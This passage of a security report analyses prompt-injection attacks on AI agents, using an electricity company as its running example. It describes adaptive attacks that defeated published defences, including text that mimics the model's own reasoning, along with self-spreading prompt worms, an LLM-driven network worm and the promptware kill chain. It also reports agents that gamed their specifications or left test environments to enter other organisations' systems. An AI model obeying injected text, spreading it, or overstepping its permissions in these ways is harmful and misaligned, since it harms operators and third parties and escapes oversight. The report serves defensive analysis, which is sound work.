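In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to them. Some respondents had raised the worry with NIST that attackers would adapt in this way. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

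The developers had mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs that weren't tailored to them. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt to each defence. In their automated attacks, a program writes a piece of text, tries it on the defended model, scores how close it came to working, and uses the score to write the next attempt. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of attacks succeeded.

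The defence Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. Known attacks beat it as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign trains a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them, but the adaptive attack raised the success rate against it from 2% to 96%. Of the four detectors, which are programs that scan text for signs of an attack, the most resistant let the adaptive attack through 71% of the time.

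A more ingenious defence, MELON, runs the agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the same material. If the agent attempts the same action in both runs, the material must have prompted it, so MELON raises an alarm. The automated attack beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of the defence. When given one, it produced injected text that stayed inactive during the summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

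Of the 12 defenses, StruQ (short for "structured queries") is the closest to the fix used for databases. It trains a model to follow instructions from one part of its input and treat the rest as data. Nasr and colleagues' attack on it succeeded in every case they tried, typically by making the data look like instructions from the system's developer. The training had given the model only a tendency to follow one part of its input, which the right text could overcome.

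The attackers in this study could use a lot of computing power, and when they attacked a detector they saw its confidence score after every attempt. An attacker emailing an electricity company would get much less feedback. Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether each defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break, and that security researchers normally assume a well-equipped attacker. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

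All 12 defences rely on a model to resist or detect malicious instructions. None of them prevents those instructions from reaching the part of the system that can act, so the study is not evidence against designs that do prevent this.

### Competitions and system cards

A public competition better shows what a crowd of motivated people can do to whole agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a code comment, and had to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's reply to its user also had to show no sign that anything was wrong.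 For example, an agent sorting an inbox might mark an important deadline as read and leave it out of a summary that otherwise looked normal.

About 3% of attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between capability and safety was weak and could easily have been due to chance, and Dziemian and colleagues think that how a developer trains its models matters more.

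In an earlier and larger contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack AI agents. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show the same pattern a year later, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An agent that reads suppliers' emails is exposed to indirect attacks.

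Developers also publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes several tests of prompt injection. Some compare the model with and without "probes", which inspect material from tools before the model acts on it.

| Setting | The attacker | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
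|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, office tools and computer screens | Fixed set of attacks from competitions | 0.1% after 1 attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not reported |
| Coding | Adaptive program, 200 attempts per scenario | 9.26% of attempts | 2.05% |
| Coding | Stronger version of the same program | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer by its screen | Adaptive program, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
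| Web browsing | Attacks written against an older model | 2.64% of attempts | 0% in 110 scenarios |

The highest figure in the table is more than 500 times the lowest, although both are for the same product. A success rate depends on the model, the task and the attacker, and the attacker seems to matter at least as much as the model.

Fable 5.1 has a filter against cybersecurity misuse, which passes any request it flags to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came from one of them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. The new model may therefore be far more robust than the 56.87% figure suggests, but customers get the whole product, and its misuse filter increased the exposure to hijacking.

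The perfect score may also be less reliable than it appears, because Gray Swan, which built the attacking program, trained the original version against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new one. CAISI's experiments showed that designing attacks for the model under test can make a large difference.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is a fair example of the optimistic view. It reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, and an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark. By September, that benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8% for the same model after 15 attempts. Other test conditions had also changed, so the new attacks may not explain all of the increase, but a score against older attacks goes out of date quickly.

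Models seem to be improving when the test stays the same. On the September version of the benchmark, Fable 5.1's result after 15 attempts was 1.0%, compared with 6.5% for its predecessor and 9.2% for the best model from another developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes.

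### From the laboratory to the inbox

These percentages do not measure how often attackers hijack agents in ordinary use. Participants in Gray Swan's contest could read the agent's conversation before writing their attacks, and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks limited to a single exchange with the agent. They did not test attackers who adjust their approach over several exchanges, who might do better.

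Products that people use have this weakness. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) cites several real-world incidents involving stolen data and attackers running their own programs. Its sources are security researchers who break commercial products and publish the method. Such demonstrations are stronger evidence than tests in a simulated office, because the product and its safeguards are real, but they do not show how many criminals are trying the same thing.

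The risk of a hijacking depends heavily on the number of attempts. If one email in 10,000 carries an attack, the electricity company's agent, which receives 200 emails a day, will meet one every 50 days on average. If 1% of attacks work, the average wait for a first hijacking is almost 14 years. An attacker who targets the company and sends five attacks a day will make 100 attempts, the average number needed for one success, in 20 days.

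### A hundred attempts at 1%

Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. If the model were ten times as robust, with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who made 500 attempts would still have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

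Detection can change this a lot. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting the company's security team, who then shut the attacker out. On each attempt, the attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 4.95% chance of being caught (5% of the 99% of attempts that fail). Otherwise the attack continues. The attacker succeeds before being caught about 17% of the time, however many attempts they were prepared to make. Anthropic makes the general point that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection, and David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, which may show that someone is still refining an attack.

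The calculation assumes that the team can shut the attacker out. If he can return under a new name each time they catch him, five identities raise his chance of success to about 60%. The calculation also assumes that the company notices failed attacks. An agent that ignores a strange instruction and continues its work may leave nothing unusual in the logs.

A rate limit slows the attacker down, though it does not change the odds that any one attempt succeeds. If the company's software accepts only one email a day from any unfamiliar sender, 100 attempts from one address will take more than three months, which gives the security team time to notice. An attacker who does not care which company he hijacks can avoid the limit by sending one email to each of 100 companies.

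Real attempts are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in tests. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The later Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern when operating a computer through its screen. VentureBeat gives a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, whereas independent attempts would have made at least one success almost certain by about the 30th.

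This probably happens because an average combines easy targets with hard ones. Imagine 100 companies with an average success rate of 1% per attempt. In ten of them, the agent's setup gives each attempt a 10% chance, and in the other 90 no attempt works. After 100 attempts on each company, the attacker has almost certainly hijacked those ten and no others. If every attempt on every company had an independent 1% chance, the attacker would have hijacked about 63. A company that knows only the average can't tell which group it is in.

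Earlier attempts can also help later ones succeed, because the attacker learns. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had originally worked against, at least half worked again. The low success rates in the contest include the failed attempts people made while searching for a method. Once an attacker has a method that works, his next attempt may have a 50% chance of success instead of 1%.

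An attacker may also be able to search for a working attack in private. Anyone can pay for access to a popular model, build a rough copy of a company's agent and practise on it. The company would see none of the failed attempts, so its detection and rate limits could not help until the email carrying the finished attack arrived. An outsider rarely knows the agent's instructions and tools, so the copy will not be exact, and some attacks that work on it will fail against the real agent. The AI developer might notice the practice if it monitors its customers, but not if the attacker runs an openly available model on his own machine.

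Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that when an organisation's testers collect thousands of successful attacks, they may have found the same attack thousands of times. Zorz also reports a case in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A long list of fixed failures is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist a new attack.

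### Designs that restore a boundary

The software around a model might be able to keep commands and data apart even if the model cannot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs meant to ensure that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. They assume that an attacker may fool the model, and they arrange the system so that the attacker gains little by doing so.

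| Design | How it works | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent cannot react to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything from outside | An attacker can change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a simple answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can produce a wrong answer about itself |
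| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads outside text, while another reads the text but has no tools | False information can still pass between them |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task, and ordinary software runs it | False information can still enter the program as a value |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Later replies may lack useful context |

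The fifth and most ambitious design comes from CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Suppose the electricity company asks an agent of this type to update the schedule with the delivery date from a supplier's latest email. The main model receives only that request and writes a short program with three steps: fetch the email, have a second model extract the delivery date, and enter the date in the schedule. Ordinary software then runs the program. The second model reads the email but has no tools.

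If the email contains a hidden order for ten more transformers, the second model may well return nonsense instead of a date. But nothing gets ordered, because no step in the program places an order. This is very close to a parameterised query, because the command is complete before the outsider's text arrives, and the text can only fill a blank. The program also shows where each value comes from and which tool it goes to, so the company can check in advance whether text from outside could reach anywhere dangerous.

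The attacker can still supply a false date, because software can check that the second model has returned a date but not that the date is true. A false date might lead the company to plan switching operations for a day when the new transformer has not arrived. Suppliers have long been able to lie to the company by telephone, and it can deal with this problem in the same way, by confirming anything important with somebody else.

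These designs also make agents less useful. Suppose the supplier writes that the part is discontinued, offers two replacements and mentions that one of them needs a different mounting. A clerk would look up the mounting and reply, but the main model cannot, because it never reads the email and its program has no step for this case. Either the engineers anticipate such emails or a person has to deal with them. Companies want agents rather than ordinary scripts largely because agents can handle the unexpected.

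Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that their designs deliberately stop an agent from doing arbitrary tasks, and they think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. No single design suits all ten applications they work through. A customer service chatbot can work with a fixed list of actions. They list only the dual-model design for a software engineering agent, which has to read unfamiliar code and documentation and then act on it.

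The electricity company may find this trade-off acceptable, because most of its emails concern dates, prices and order numbers, which fit well into blanks, and a person can read the rest. The designs are much less attractive to a company that wants one agent to run a whole department. So operators can separate commands from data when they use language models, but only by giving up some of the agent's freedom to decide what to do next.

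### Clerks and agents

A sceptic could say that this is an old problem. Fraudsters have always used text to deceive staff, and a clerk who receives a forged invoice faces the same difficulty as the agent. No organisation has found a way to stop clerks from ever being deceived. Banks and power companies still operate because they divide duties among staff and call suppliers to check requests, which limits what one deceived clerk can do.

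The comparison with deceiving staff holds in several respects. Some of the most effective methods in Gray Swan's contest were standard confidence tricks, such as promising rewards, threatening punishment or telling the target not to think too hard about the request. The remedies also transfer well. David C's rule about privileges means, in effect, that a persuasive letter should not be enough to get the company's money. An input flaw with no known cure inside the component that reads the input is a serious departure for software but normal for organisations. The ordinary-security view is strongest when it treats the agent as a member of staff who will sometimes be fooled.

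A human clerk is harder to rehearse against than an AI model. A fraudster cannot try 500 letters in private on an exact copy of a company's purchasing clerk. Clerks also differ from one another, while the same text can work on every copy of a model and sometimes on other developers' models. A clerk remembers earlier attempts, so after the third peculiar email in a week she becomes suspicious and mentions it to a colleague. An agent that starts each task afresh will treat the hundredth attempt like the first, unless someone has built software to keep count.

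Some attacks on models have no human equivalent. The most successful method in the contest, by a small margin, was to insert text that imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model continues as though it had already decided to act. A fraudulent letter can flatter or frighten a clerk, but she won't mistake its words for her own thoughts. Experience with fraud is therefore a poor guide to which messages will fool an agent, though it is still a good guide to limiting the damage.

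Agents also have advantages over human staff. A company can test an agent with thousands of forged emails overnight, and a developer can improve every copy at once. Agents also do not get tired. Their biggest advantage is that engineers can divide up their work in ways that would be impossible with a person. A clerk who has read a persuasive letter still remembers it when she makes a phone call, but the electricity company can have a model that cannot make calls read the letter and pass only a single date to another model that acts on it.

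## Whether autonomy changes the harm or only its speed

A hijacked agent can take hundreds of further steps towards the attacker's goal before anyone looks at what it is doing, whereas a clerk who falls for a forged letter may make one bad payment and then return to her other work. On the distinct-pathway view, this autonomy is a reason to expect harm on a new scale. A defender of the ordinary-security view can answer that autonomy only makes familiar harms happen faster.

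"Autonomy" can mean that an agent acts without approval, changes its plan when blocked, or continues after the attacker has left. Attackers already get some of these advantages from stolen passwords and from worms, programs that copy themselves between computers.

| | Thief with a stolen password | Conventional worm | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without approval | Yes, within the account's permissions | Yes | Yes, within the agent's permissions |
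| Adapts to obstacles | Yes, because a person is directing the attack | Only in ways its author programmed | Yes, as far as the model's ability allows |
| Continues after the attacker leaves | Only if he leaves software behind | Yes | Until the task ends, or longer if the agent stores the instructions |

### Acting, adapting and continuing

Acting without approval is the least novel of these. A thief who has the purchasing manager's password can place an order without anyone's permission, and with a simple script he can place a thousand. A hijacked agent adds speed mainly in work that used to take some thought. It could postpone 300 repairs and write a plausible reason for each, which might take a human thief days.

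Adapting matters more, because until recently it required a person. Mastrogiacomo (2025), in *AI Agents Are Eroding the Foundations of Cybersecurity*, observes that even sophisticated intruders have had to direct their attacks continuously, which tends to give them away, for example through bursts of activity during working hours. An agent can test one approach after another without leaving that pattern. Mastrogiacomo, who works in identity security, relies on professional experience, but an experiment now supports part of the argument.

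Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to work out how to enter each machine it finds, which they describe in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices, which they had seeded with common vulnerabilities. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. It also read published security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Defenders can stop a conventional worm by patching the fixed set of flaws it relies on, but this worm can look for another flaw if one is patched.

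The worm was slow, however, at twenty machines in a week. The WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. The comparison is rough because the test network was small, but it suggests that adaptation mainly widens the range of machines an attack can reach. The test was also fairly easy, since the network was full of known weaknesses. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that patching, cancelling stolen credentials and dividing the network into sections would still block the worm's paths.

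Guan and colleagues' worm is an attacker's own software, not an agent hijacked from someone else. A hijacked agent could adapt in the same way and might run on a much more capable model. But its owner can turn it off, a weakness the worm lacks.

Software that keeps causing harm after its author loses control of it is not new. *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat* (Edwards, 2026) describes a worm that Robert Morris, a graduate student, released in November 1988. Within 24 hours it had infected roughly 10% of all computers connected to the early internet. Morris had only wanted to measure the network's size, but a coding error made the worm copy itself far faster than he expected. According to Edwards, he tried to send removal instructions, but the network was too clogged to deliver them.

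AI agents are new in that they can both pursue a goal in the attacker's absence and change their approach on the way. A thief can adapt but has to be present, and a conventional worm can run without its author but cannot invent a new method.

### Prompt injection as the start of a campaign

This combination is the basis of the "promptware" model. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection has become the first step in longer attacks that resemble malware campaigns. Their "kill chain" lists the stages an attack can go through, so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. They applied it to 36 prominent studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

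| Stage | What happens | What the 36 cases show |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Malicious instructions reach the model | Attackers used web pages, emails, images and calendar invitations |
| Privilege escalation | The instructions get the model to break its rules | Common from the start |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out which files and tools it can reach | One case, in 2024 |
| Persistence | The instructions stay in memory or in stored documents | 12 of the 21 cases since the start of 2025 |
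| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | Two cases |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | 8 of the 21 cases since the start of 2025 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what he wanted | Mostly stolen data, but also payments, hostile programs and control of smart home devices |

The attacks have come to cover more stages. None of the three cases from 2023 covered four or more, but 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then did. No case covered more than five.

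This trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, who have a reason to make each one more elaborate than the last. The number of stages is also a poor measure of the damage, since a two-stage attack on an agent with access to a bank account could be worse than a five-stage attack on a shared calendar.

Reconnaissance is the stage of an attack that would make the most use of a model's ability to adapt. An ordinary intruder studies a target before entering it, whereas promptware might enter an application its creator knows nothing about and have the model work out what is worth stealing. But reconnaissance appears in only one of the 36 cases. Attackers usually choose a product and plan the steps in advance, much as writers of conventional malware do.

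Some of the attacks also turn into ordinary ones. In several cases, the injected text only started malware on the victim's machine, and the malware then provided lasting access and remote control. Security teams have been hunting for this kind of malware for decades.

In a shorter article with the same title, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) call most discussion of prompt injection "dangerously myopic" because it concentrates on the entry point. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), they propose assuming that malicious text will get in and interrupting the later stages of the attack. For example, defenders can restrict what the agent may do or stop it from storing instructions. This is close to David C's advice, and most of it is conventional security applied to a new kind of malware.

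### Prompts that copy themselves

Lateral movement is the stage at which one hijacking could become thousands. As early as 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* described a mock email telling an AI assistant to send the same instruction to all the user's contacts, and noted that prompts themselves can be seen as worms.

A 2024 study called Morris II tested the idea on email assistants that store old messages and consult them when writing new ones. According to Matsuoka, the researchers used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the collapsed energy company Enron. A poisoned message could get an assistant to copy it into outgoing mail together with confidential information. In one configuration, about one in five messages written by an infected assistant compromised another assistant. The researchers also built a detector that looks for output suspiciously similar to the input. It caught every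 copy in their tests and raised a false alarm 1.5% of the time. They ran all of these tests in email software they had built, and in some versions a person had to send the draft.

Lee and Tiwari (2024) found in *Prompt Infection* that malicious prompts could also spread among agents that work together, even when the agents did not share all their messages. Labeling text that came from another agent reduced the spread considerably when combined with other safeguards.

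The most realistic test used OpenClaw, an agent framework with more than 40,000 active installations. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran unmodified copies on a private network. A single message could get an agent to save the attacker's instructions in its own settings, carry them out after a restart and pass them on to other agents. The whole cycle succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. In all 90 further trials, the saved instructions survived five restarts.

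Some agents refused to carry out the harmful part but still passed the message on. Zhang and colleagues call them "asymptomatic carriers". An agent with no access to anything valuable could therefore still be a serious risk if it communicates with one that has such access. The message became weaker when it spread only as text that each model rewrote. A directive from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a colleague, and these chains averaged three steps, compared with more than four for other methods, in tests that stopped at five.

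Zhang and colleagues then projected an outbreak among 40,000 agents, each contacting five others per cycle. If operators clean 5% of the infected agents per cycle, the infected share settles at 95% to 97% of all agents. If they clean half, it still settles at 37% to 58%, depending on the model.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, infections spread between agents as in an epidemic. When each agent contacts *k* others per cycle and each contact has a chance *s* of causing an infection, the outbreak dies out only if operators clean more than *ks*/(1 + *ks*) of the infected agents per cycle. If the chance is 63%, they have to clean more than 76% when each agent contacts five others, but only about 39% when it contacts one. Reducing the number of others each agent contacts can therefore help as much as cleaning up faster.

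The projection is probably too gloomy. It assumes that all agents are equally connected and that a cleaned agent can catch the same infection again, although an operator who has just cleaned one would have every reason to protect it. Isolation is an old remedy, and OpenClaw already includes a setting for it that stopped the infection completely in the tests. But Matsuoka notes that none of the 82 public configurations in Zhang and colleagues' survey had it switched on.

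Differences between products may not contain the spread either. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that crosses from one agent framework to another through files the agents save. Changes to a system's design do seem to help. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that four such changes cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2% in a test with six cooperating agents.

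There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. Matsuoka cites a study that examined 98,380 publicly available add-ons for agents and confirmed that 157 were malicious, none of which caused a self-spreading outbreak. Matsuoka also looked for any public record of an attack in which dormant instructions activated across many agents and destroyed data, and found none up to 5 August 2026.

### Four hours or five minutes

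If a hijacked agent takes *r* harmful actions an hour and the company needs *T* hours to notice and stop it, the agent takes *r* × *T* harmful actions in total. An agent that acts every few seconds can therefore take many before a person responds. *SoK* makes the time from detection to containment one of its five criteria for judging AI in critical infrastructure.

Suppose an attacker gets the electricity company's agent to postpone essential repairs. The agent postpones one every ten seconds, while a thief with a stolen password would need two minutes for each. If the alarm goes off at night and an engineer blocks the account four hours later, the thief has postponed 120 repairs and the agent 1,440. If software blocks the account automatically after five minutes, the thief has postponed two and the agent 30. The company would have to stop the agent within 20 minutes to limit it to the 120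 repairs that the thief postponed in four hours.

If the scheduling system accepts no more than 20 changes an hour, the agent can postpone only 80 repairs in four hours, fewer than the thief could manage without the limit. The company can also restore the schedule from a copy that the agent can't access.

An agent's speed hardly matters when people have to carry out the switching operations it recommends. If it sent the control room 1,000 recommendations in a minute, it would only attract attention. Speed would matter far more if the company gave the agent direct control of the switches, because the agent could cut power to a hospital before anyone had read the alarm.

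A delayed response allows much more harm when the hijacking spreads from agent to agent. One agent that acts at a steady rate does twice the harm if the response takes twice as long. But if the number of hijacked agents doubles every hour, the response team faces four of them after two hours and 1,024 after ten.

Switching off the agent may not end the attack. *SoK* describes a scenario in which a grid operator's AI assistant draws on a compromised source and recommends an unsafe switching action. Other tools then reuse the false information, which delays containment. Matsuoka adds that deleting a malicious email does not remove instructions an agent has already stored, and that restoring an infected backup can bring them back.

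The timing argument depends on the attacker being in a hurry. A spy who wants to spend a year reading the company's network plans has good reason to make the agent work slowly, since a sudden burst of activity is easy to notice. Autonomy is useful to that spy because the agent keeps working without supervision.

### Old worms and off switches

Worms have spread at machine speed and without human direction since 1988, and society has recovered each time. Even NotPetya, which caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017, was not a catastrophe as this report defines it. This history is a good reason to doubt that speed and autonomy alone would cause one.

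The history is less reassuring about defenders, who have been slow to patch known flaws. According to Edwards, the Morris worm used flaws that administrators knew about and had not bothered to patch. Nearly thirty years later, WannaCry and NotPetya exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. Organisations survived their slow patching partly because each worm could use only a few flaws. Guan and colleagues warn that a worm able to exploit new flaws within days of their publication could outpace patching at most organisations.

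Another objection is that many agents depend on models running on somebody else's servers. In February 2026, OpenClaw agents ran mainly on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Edwards calls this a "kill switch", because the companies can see what the agents are doing and could block suspicious accounts. Morris had no such switch for his worm in 1988, and victims of ordinary password theft don't have one either.

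The switch works only if the provider recognises the attack, and many hijacked agents would look like busy customers. It also does nothing against models that people run on their own machines. Guan and colleagues' worm runs an openly available model on the computers it has taken over, so no provider can disconnect it. Cutting off an agent that a company depends on also causes a small outage.

Operators can build their own automatic "circuit breakers", which Mastrogiacomo recommends for pausing an agent without "a frantic midnight call to an engineer". This is the five-minute response in the electricity company's case. The company would have to tolerate some false alarms, and an attacker might set off the breaker on purpose to stop the agent. For an agent that schedules maintenance, a few hours of downtime is probably acceptable.

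### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can automate too, and circuit breakers are one example. Some of the best public figures on automated defence come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners have used AI since April 2026 to search important software for security flaws. Finding flaws in advance is different from stopping a hijacked agent, but the figures show which parts of defence AI speeds up.

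Anthropic publishes a running count of vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave the figures for May, which Anthropic has since updated.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, patched | 97 | 629 |
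| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled in five months, but the backlog tripled. The true backlog may be smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports in the November total directly to maintainers, and these may include false alarms. By November, Anthropic's models had also produced almost 38,000 candidate flaws, most of which nobody outside the company had checked.

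VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September, while the list of findings grew by almost 12,000 in the same period. According to the German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the figures differ because VulnCheck counted only entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which the maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, gives the harsher reading, but most of the reported flaws remain unfixed on either count.

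Human review is the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had been able to review by hand only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Maintainers then have to check the reports themselves. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because the supposed flaws were not vulnerabilities.

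A company that controls its own software can fix it faster. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Many of those may have been minor. The electricity company, by contrast, has to wait for its vendors to write a patch and then find a time to install it. *SoK* points out that critical infrastructure runs continuously, often on old equipment, and offers few opportunities for testing.

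However, attackers do not exploit every unfixed flaw. VulnCheck identified 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them.

Defenders can also protect themselves before they install a fix. If word leaks of a serious flaw in the software behind many websites, the owners can close the affected parts of their sites until they patch the software. They cannot do this for a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

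### Harm without an attacker

Agents also do damage when nobody has hijacked them. In the Australian gym-booking case of August 2026, an assistant removed a stranger from a waiting list while trying to help its user. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate attributed this to specification gaming, meaning that the agent found a shortcut that technically achieved the goal but conflicted with what the user intended. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in mid-2026 that AI agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

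In one sense, it makes no difference who supplied the goal. The person on the waiting list would still have lost their place if a rival had hijacked the assistant. The size of the loss depended on what the assistant could change and whether anyone could change it back.

But the source of the goal affects which harm occurs. The gym assistant's task was finished once it had booked the class, whereas an attacker who wants to cause harm will choose the coldest evening of the year, hide the evidence and try again after a failure. Suppose the electricity company's agent could contribute to 1,000 mistakes, only one of which would endanger lives. An accident will probably produce one of the other 999, while a well-informed attacker will look for the dangerous one. Incidents without an attacker are therefore good evidence of what agents can do, but they may badly understate the harm a deliberate hijacking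 could cause.

The company also has to know where the goal came from before it can repair the damage. After a hijacking, it should cancel the agent's keys, find out how the malicious text got in and search the agent's memory for stored instructions. If there was no attacker, that search will find nothing, and the agent may do the same thing again unless someone changes its task, its permissions or the model.

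## Whether broad authority and shared models make failures larger

A hijacked agent that is fast and persistent is still a minor problem if it can reach almost nothing. Its reach depends partly on how much it can do within one system and partly on how many systems it can access. The total damage also depends on how many operators rely on the same model or vendor.

| | At the electricity company | What more of it gives an attacker |
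|---|---|---|
| Depth | Whether the agent recommends a switching operation or carries it out | More serious actions |
| Breadth | Whether it can use only the order book, or also email, payroll and the repair schedule | More kinds of damage from one hijacking |
| Sharing | Whether other electricity companies run the same agent | More victims for each attack he develops |

The company sets the depth and breadth of an AI system's authority when it grants permissions, and it can limit both by applying least privilege. Whether other companies use the same model depends largely on what they buy, so the company can't prevent that sharing by changing its own settings.

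### Keys and trust

Broad authority is risky partly because an agent stores the credentials for many systems in one place. Krebs on Security (2026) reports a warning from Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, about people who run the OpenClaw agent and have left its control page open to the internet. This is an ordinary mistake, but anyone who finds such a page can read every credential the agent uses. O'Reilly said an attacker could then impersonate the owner to their contacts, insert messages into conversations and copy out data in a way that looks like normal traffic.

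An attacker who compromises one agent can also reach other agents that trust it. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up accounts. An attacker compromises a scheduling component that the company bought from an outside supplier. Because the company checked the agent's permissions only at start-up, the attacker can use the agent's account-management functions. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

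Suppose the electricity company adds a second agent, which sends out repair crews and accepts the maintenance agent's schedule as correct. Someone who hijacks the maintenance agent can send every crew to the wrong end of the region, even though that agent has no access to the dispatch system. To prevent this, the company would have to check the schedule at the point where the second agent acts on it.

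### A thousand electricity companies

Sharing a model can change how many failures happen at once, even if the average number stays the same. Suppose each of 1,000 electricity companies has a 1% chance per year that someone compromises its agent.

If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, and the compromises are independent, about 10 companies are compromised in an average year. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so the number almost always falls between 2 and 20. The chance of 50 or more is less than one in a billion billion.

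Now suppose all 1,000 companies share one weakness, which attackers have a 1% chance of finding in any year. An average of 10 companies are still hacked each year, but in 99 years out of 100 none are, and in the other year all 1,000 are hacked at once.

In a middle case, the shared attack works on only 30% of the companies. Each company also has a 0.7% chance of being compromised by an unrelated attack, which keeps its total risk at 1%.

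| | Average per year | Usual year | Chance of 50 or more | Size of the bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | About 10 | Practically zero | About 20 |
| Partly shared | 10 | About 7 | 1% | About 305 |
| Fully shared | 10 | 0 | 1% | 1,000 |

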